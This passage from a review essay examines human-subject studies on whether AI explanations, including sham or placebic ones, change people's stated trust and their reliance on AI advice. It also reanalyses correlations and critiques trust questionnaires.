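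Whether such explanations help overall depends almost entirely on how often the AI is right. If it is right 80% of the time, they raise accuracy by about 2.5 points (0.8 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 4.6). If it is right 52% of the time, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made advice more persuasive regardless of its quality. A sham explanation could have had the same effect, so the content may have contributed nothing.

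Lai and Tan's hotel-review study is still the best sham-controlled evidence on single decisions. Its participants apparently became more accurate by following a good classifier more often, not by spotting its mistakes.

Explanations are less likely to help someone judge a single case than learn a rule, for two reasons. First, people in the chess and pension studies could apply what they had read to the next problem, and the tests measured this, whereas someone deciding whether to accept one piece of advice has to get all the benefit from one explanation. Second, a feature attribution shows why the AI gave its answer, not whether the answer is right, so it helps only if the person can recognise a bad reason. This may be why people did so well with written arguments about LSAT questions, where readers can check each step themselves.

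An explanation's content is therefore most likely to help when it teaches a rule that people don't already know and can use again. Exposing a bias is one example, because it teaches a rule about the model. On a single case, content should help when the reader can check the explanation against something she knows or can see, but no experiment with a good sham has yet confirmed this.

Learning about a bias might also improve later decisions about individual cases. Someone who has worked out that a classifier relies on snow has good reason to doubt it when it labels a husky in snow a wolf. Colin and colleagues did not test this, because their participants predicted the classifier's answers and did not decide whether to accept them. A follow-up could train people with real or shuffled heatmaps, take the heatmaps away, and count how often each group rejects the classifier's wrong answers and accepts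 its right ones.

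## Why do stated trust and behaviour come apart?

People can say they trust an AI and then ignore its advice, or follow an AI they say they distrust. Pupils on the maths website, for instance, accepted more exercises with a placebo explanation than with no explanation, but reported similar trust. Researchers who record only ratings or only behaviour can therefore misjudge the effect of a sham explanation.

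### Rereading the same tweets

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) measured both stated trust and behaviour. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which explanations never raised stated trust. The 286 participants first marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then marked the same tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's answers on the screen, so the researchers could see which answers people changed. Depending on the condition, the screen highlighted the four words that counted most for the classifier, four random words or none. Participants then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire.

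The results for the two better classifiers follow, as percentages of the cases in which a person could have made each switch.

| Classifier | Measure | No highlights | Random | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% right | Stated trust | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| | Switched to its right answer | 26% | 19% | 32% |
| | Switched to its wrong answer | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| 76% right | Stated trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
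| | Switched to its right answer | 33% | 19% | 27% |
| | Switched to its wrong answer | 11% | 13% | 12% |

With the 97% classifier, people reported the same trust after real and random highlights, and slightly more without any. But they switched to the classifier's wrong answers most often with real highlights, 19 percentage points more than with random ones, and least often without any. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people think when they fill in a questionnaire but may follow advice without much thought, much as Langer described in her photocopier study.

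The 19-point difference is based on very few decisions. This classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so each person had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people per condition, 36% is about 11 people and 17% is about five. The 19-point difference is less than two standard errors, though the difference between real highlights and no highlights was significant. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

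Other behaviour in the experiment matches the questionnaire answers better. With both classifiers, people were less likely to switch to right answers after random highlights than without highlights, and they also reported less trust. With the 76% classifier, they more often abandoned a wrong answer that matched the classifier's prediction (19% of opportunities, compared with 5% without highlights). Whether stated trust matches behaviour in this experiment therefore depends partly on which behaviour one examines.

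### Checking more without reporting less trust

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that made a similar comparison with more people per group. For each of eight claims, 208 people saw an AI's verdict and decided whether to use it or do more research. They could open two evidence documents with a click. Some participants read why the AI had reached its verdict, and others read what made it more or less certain. The control group read only a sentence such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty."

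The condition that Warren and colleagues call "no explanation" in effect gave participants a placebic explanation, because its sentence took the place of an explanation and repeated a verdict and a percentage already on the screen.

Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, and neither did the share of verdicts they used. But 83% of the placebic group opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with real explanations. The placebic group also rated its explanations less helpful (3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 and 3.9). People evidently noticed that their explanation was uninformative and looked for the missing information elsewhere. With about 70 people per group, the researchers could have missed a difference in trust smaller than half a standard deviation.

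Changes in trust without changes in behaviour also occur. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked about 300 people which university students were likely to drop out. Half the participants saw the AI's advice at once, and half made their own decision first. Highlighting the most relevant student data had opposite effects on stated trust in the two procedures:

| Stated trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
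|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Own decision first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

People's rate of agreement with the AI showed no stable pattern of this kind. Deciding first made people more likely to end up with the AI's wrong answers but had no general effect on stated trust. Spillner and colleagues call this result surprising, and it contradicts the earlier experiments in which deciding first made people more independent.

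*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) reports a third combination. In it, 381 UK residents judged whether pictures of faces were deepfakes. Visual explanations raised their accuracy and their trust in the AI, but not their appropriate reliance on it. They often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have rated the explanations well and missed these errors.

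Ratings are also an unreliable guide to how well people decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared real decisions with ratings and with substitute tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer. Neither the ratings nor performance on the substitute tasks predicted how well people did when making the decisions themselves. The result for substitute tasks is also a reason for caution about simulatability studies, since people who can predict an AI's answers may still not know when to overrule it.

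### How closely are trust and reliance related?

The experiments above compare groups. Researchers also ask whether the individuals who report more trust are the ones who follow the AI more. The correlation is usually weak:

| Study | Stated trust and | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues, 2026 | agreement with the AI | 0.25 |
| | switching to the AI's answer | 0.25 |
| Küper and colleagues | weight of advice | 0.24 |
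| Warren and colleagues | use of the AI's verdict | 0.43 |
| | reported use of its explanations | 0.26 |
| | reported use of the evidence | −0.29 |

A correlation of 0.25 between stated trust and behaviour means that trust accounts for about 6% of the variance in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average trust also follow the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.43, that share is about 64%.

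In Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice. The paper gives much higher figures for relative AI reliance (24.1%) and relative self-reliance (21%), but its own test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures are probably correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 misreported as shares of variance.

The dermatologists who trusted the AI more were no better at telling when to follow it. With each additional point of trust on a five-point scale, relative AI reliance (accepting the AI's corrections) was about 5 percentage points higher, and relative self-reliance (keeping their own right answers) was about 7 points lower.

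The highest correlation in the table, 0.43, may be wrong. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use of the AI's verdict within each of their three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35. The groups hardly differed in average trust or use, so either the overall figure or the group figures must be wrong, perhaps because of reversed coding. The next two correlations in the table relate trust to what people said they had used, so they compare one self-report with another.

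### Explanations that people barely read

Stated trust and behaviour may differ partly because people rate explanations they have hardly looked at. In the 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues, 87% of participants missed a hidden instruction, and participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. The AI was right 73% of the time, so its answers alone could have raised their accuracy.

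The hidden instruction overstates how careless people were, because it appeared in a case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were also right more often (75.1%) than those who took over 20 seconds (66.8%), presumably because the quick choices were easy.

How an explanation looked seems to have mattered more than the information it contained. Bar charts and texts conveyed the same information as highlighting in the data table. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 4.9 times as high with charts and 6.5 times as high with texts, while highlighting had no significant effect. The estimates are very imprecise (the interval for texts runs from about 2 to 22).

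The 2025 and 2026 papers use the same task, and the sizes of two groups match exactly. They evidently share 146 participants, so they aren't independent evidence.

People can be diligent readers when the material is useful and easy to reach. In the fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people had to follow links to outside sources, and few did.

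### When checking isn't worth the effort

Skipping an explanation can be a sensible choice. If an online worker earns 10 cents for each right answer, and reading the explanations helps her correct one AI mistake in every 20 cases, reading earns her an average of half a cent more per case. She may accept the AI's answers without reading the explanations and still rate her trust in it at 2 out of 5.

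*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In easy mazes, people accepted its wrong answers as often with explanations as without. In harder mazes, where checking an explanation was less work than solving the maze alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for a correct one.

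These results show that effort and reward can change reliance. They don't show whether stated trust changes too, because Vasconcelos and colleagues did not explore the role of trust. The researchers do cite Buçinca's 2021 experiment on forcing people to think before accepting advice, in which participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The extra effort may have improved their decisions while lowering their ratings.

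### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work, a tendency psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. For this reason, Ruth Byrne, whom Spillner and colleagues cite in their 2025 paper, warns against judging explanations by self-reported trust and satisfaction.

In the experiment with tweets, participants rated their understanding about as highly without an explanation as with a real one. With the 97% classifier, the average rating was 4.1 out of 5 without highlights, 3.7 with random highlights and 3.9 with real ones. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered the rating to 2.9, compared with 3.7 without highlights and 3.8 with real ones.

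The third classifier in that experiment always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so it was right only 3% of the time. Anyone who had worked this out could have predicted its answers as well as the best classifier's, and made use of them by reversing them. But participants who saw no highlights rated its predictability at 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the best classifier. They seem to have rated how often the classifier agreed with them.

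A false sense of understanding could raise trust ratings without helping people judge any particular answer. But none of these studies tested every step of this account, and participants in the tweet experiment didn't have to predict the classifier's answers.

### One rating for many decisions

Most studies compare a single questionnaire at the end with a rate calculated from a few decisions. In the 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues, the AI contradicted a typical participant in only about six of the 15 cases. A single case could therefore change that person's switching rate by 17 percentage points. This noise weakens any correlation with trust:

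observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavioural measure)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance. The published averages suggest a reliability of roughly 0.55 for switching. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, a perfect relationship between trust and switching would produce a correlation of 0.70. Under the same assumptions, the observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.36.

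Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct, partly because they expect two measures of the same thing to correlate above 0.5 or 0.7. That threshold is too strict for such noisy data, but their conclusion probably still holds, because a correlation of 0.36 is far from 1.

Researchers can also ask about trust after each decision. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was correct.

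Participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than correct ones, and accepted half of the wrong ones compared with 84% of the correct ones. Acceptance therefore fell along with trust, though Choudhury and colleagues infer from the wrong recommendations people accepted that lower trust in bad advice doesn't necessarily lead people to reject it. Part of the apparent gap between trust and behaviour arises because trust is rated on a scale, while a recommendation is either accepted or rejected. If someone accepts any recommendation that she trusts at 4 or above, her trust can fall from 6 to 5 without changing her decision.

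The trust score also partly measures intended behaviour, because one of its three questions was how likely people were to act on the recommendation.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Trust questionnaires differ in what they measure. The 19 items that Papenmeier and colleagues used cover the system's reliability and predictability, but also people's general willingness to trust, their attitude to the system's engineers and their familiarity with automated systems. An explanation that highlights a few words can hardly change someone's familiarity with automation, so averaging all 19 items may hide a change in the few that concern the system itself.

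The most widely used questionnaire has a different flaw in that its answers don't fit well into a single trust score. Jiun-Yin Jian and two colleagues published it in 2000 for automation in general, with seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested it in *To Trust or Distrust AI* on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems operate. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the data acceptably, but a single score fitted poorly.

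On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who is both hopeful and wary might answer 6 to every statement. Researchers who want a single score reverse the answers to the five statements about distrust, so each 6 becomes a 2 and the average is 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout scores 4.0. These two people have almost the same trust score, even though the first may check every piece of advice and the second may accept it all.

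Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications also change the wording of the questionnaires, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Most studies of trust in AI don't report how well their questionnaire performed. Others use a single question or write their own questionnaire, which makes results hard to compare. Poor questionnaires could explain some of the conflicting findings about placebic explanations, but no one seems to have tested this by repeating a sham experiment with different questionnaires.

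### Trust and reliance are different things

Even a perfect questionnaire would not predict behaviour perfectly, because trust is an attitude, while reliance is an action that also depends on how confident people are in their own answers. Suppose two people correctly believe that an AI is right 75% of the time. The one who is 60% sure of her own answer should take its advice, and the one who is 90% sure should not, even though they trust the AI equally.

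People can also agree with an AI without trusting it, because they reach the same answers on their own. In the student study, people who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust but did not follow the AI more. Spillner and colleagues suggest that these participants found the AI trustworthy because it confirmed their own reasoning.

Trust ratings still have some value. None of the four correlations between trust and reliance is zero, and the same cause can affect both. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected how willing they were to follow its predictions and how much they said they trusted it. In the 2026 paper, Spillner and colleagues found no clear paradox, and think it likely that trust affects reliance together with other factors.

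Stated trust may matter most when people decide whether to use an AI at all, a decision these experiments leave out. Participants can't uninstall the AI, whereas a doctor who distrusts a diagnostic tool may never open it. Spillner and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure users' perceptions if they care about acceptance, and behaviour if they care about good decisions.

There is little direct evidence on adoption. Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians who were keener to use AI in their practice trusted its recommendations more. But the researchers measured this intention with a questionnaire before the task, so the result doesn't show that trust gained from an explanation leads anyone to adopt a system.

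### Does the rating respond to content at all?

A correlation between trust and reliance can't show whether either responds to an explanation's content. It could arise because more trusting people both report more trust and rely more on the AI. Comparing several real explanations doesn't settle the question either. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested three heatmap methods on 166 people and found no differences in trust or satisfaction, although Grad-CAM was best at helping people judge what the classifier could do. The three methods may have been equally convincing, or people may have given any heatmap the same rating. Adding a sham heatmap as a fourth condition could have distinguished between these possibilities.

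If real and sham explanations get the same ratings, people may not care about the content, or the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect that they do. The tweet experiment used the same questionnaire with several classifiers. With the 76% classifier, only the random highlights lowered stated trust, so the questionnaire can detect a reaction to content.

The equal ratings with the 97% classifier are then more likely to reflect how people used the highlights. When almost every answer is right, people have little reason to examine the highlighted words. Papenmeier and colleagues suspect that people pay more attention to a classifier that makes more mistakes. Researchers who find equal trust after real and sham explanations can check for this by repeating the comparison with a less accurate AI.
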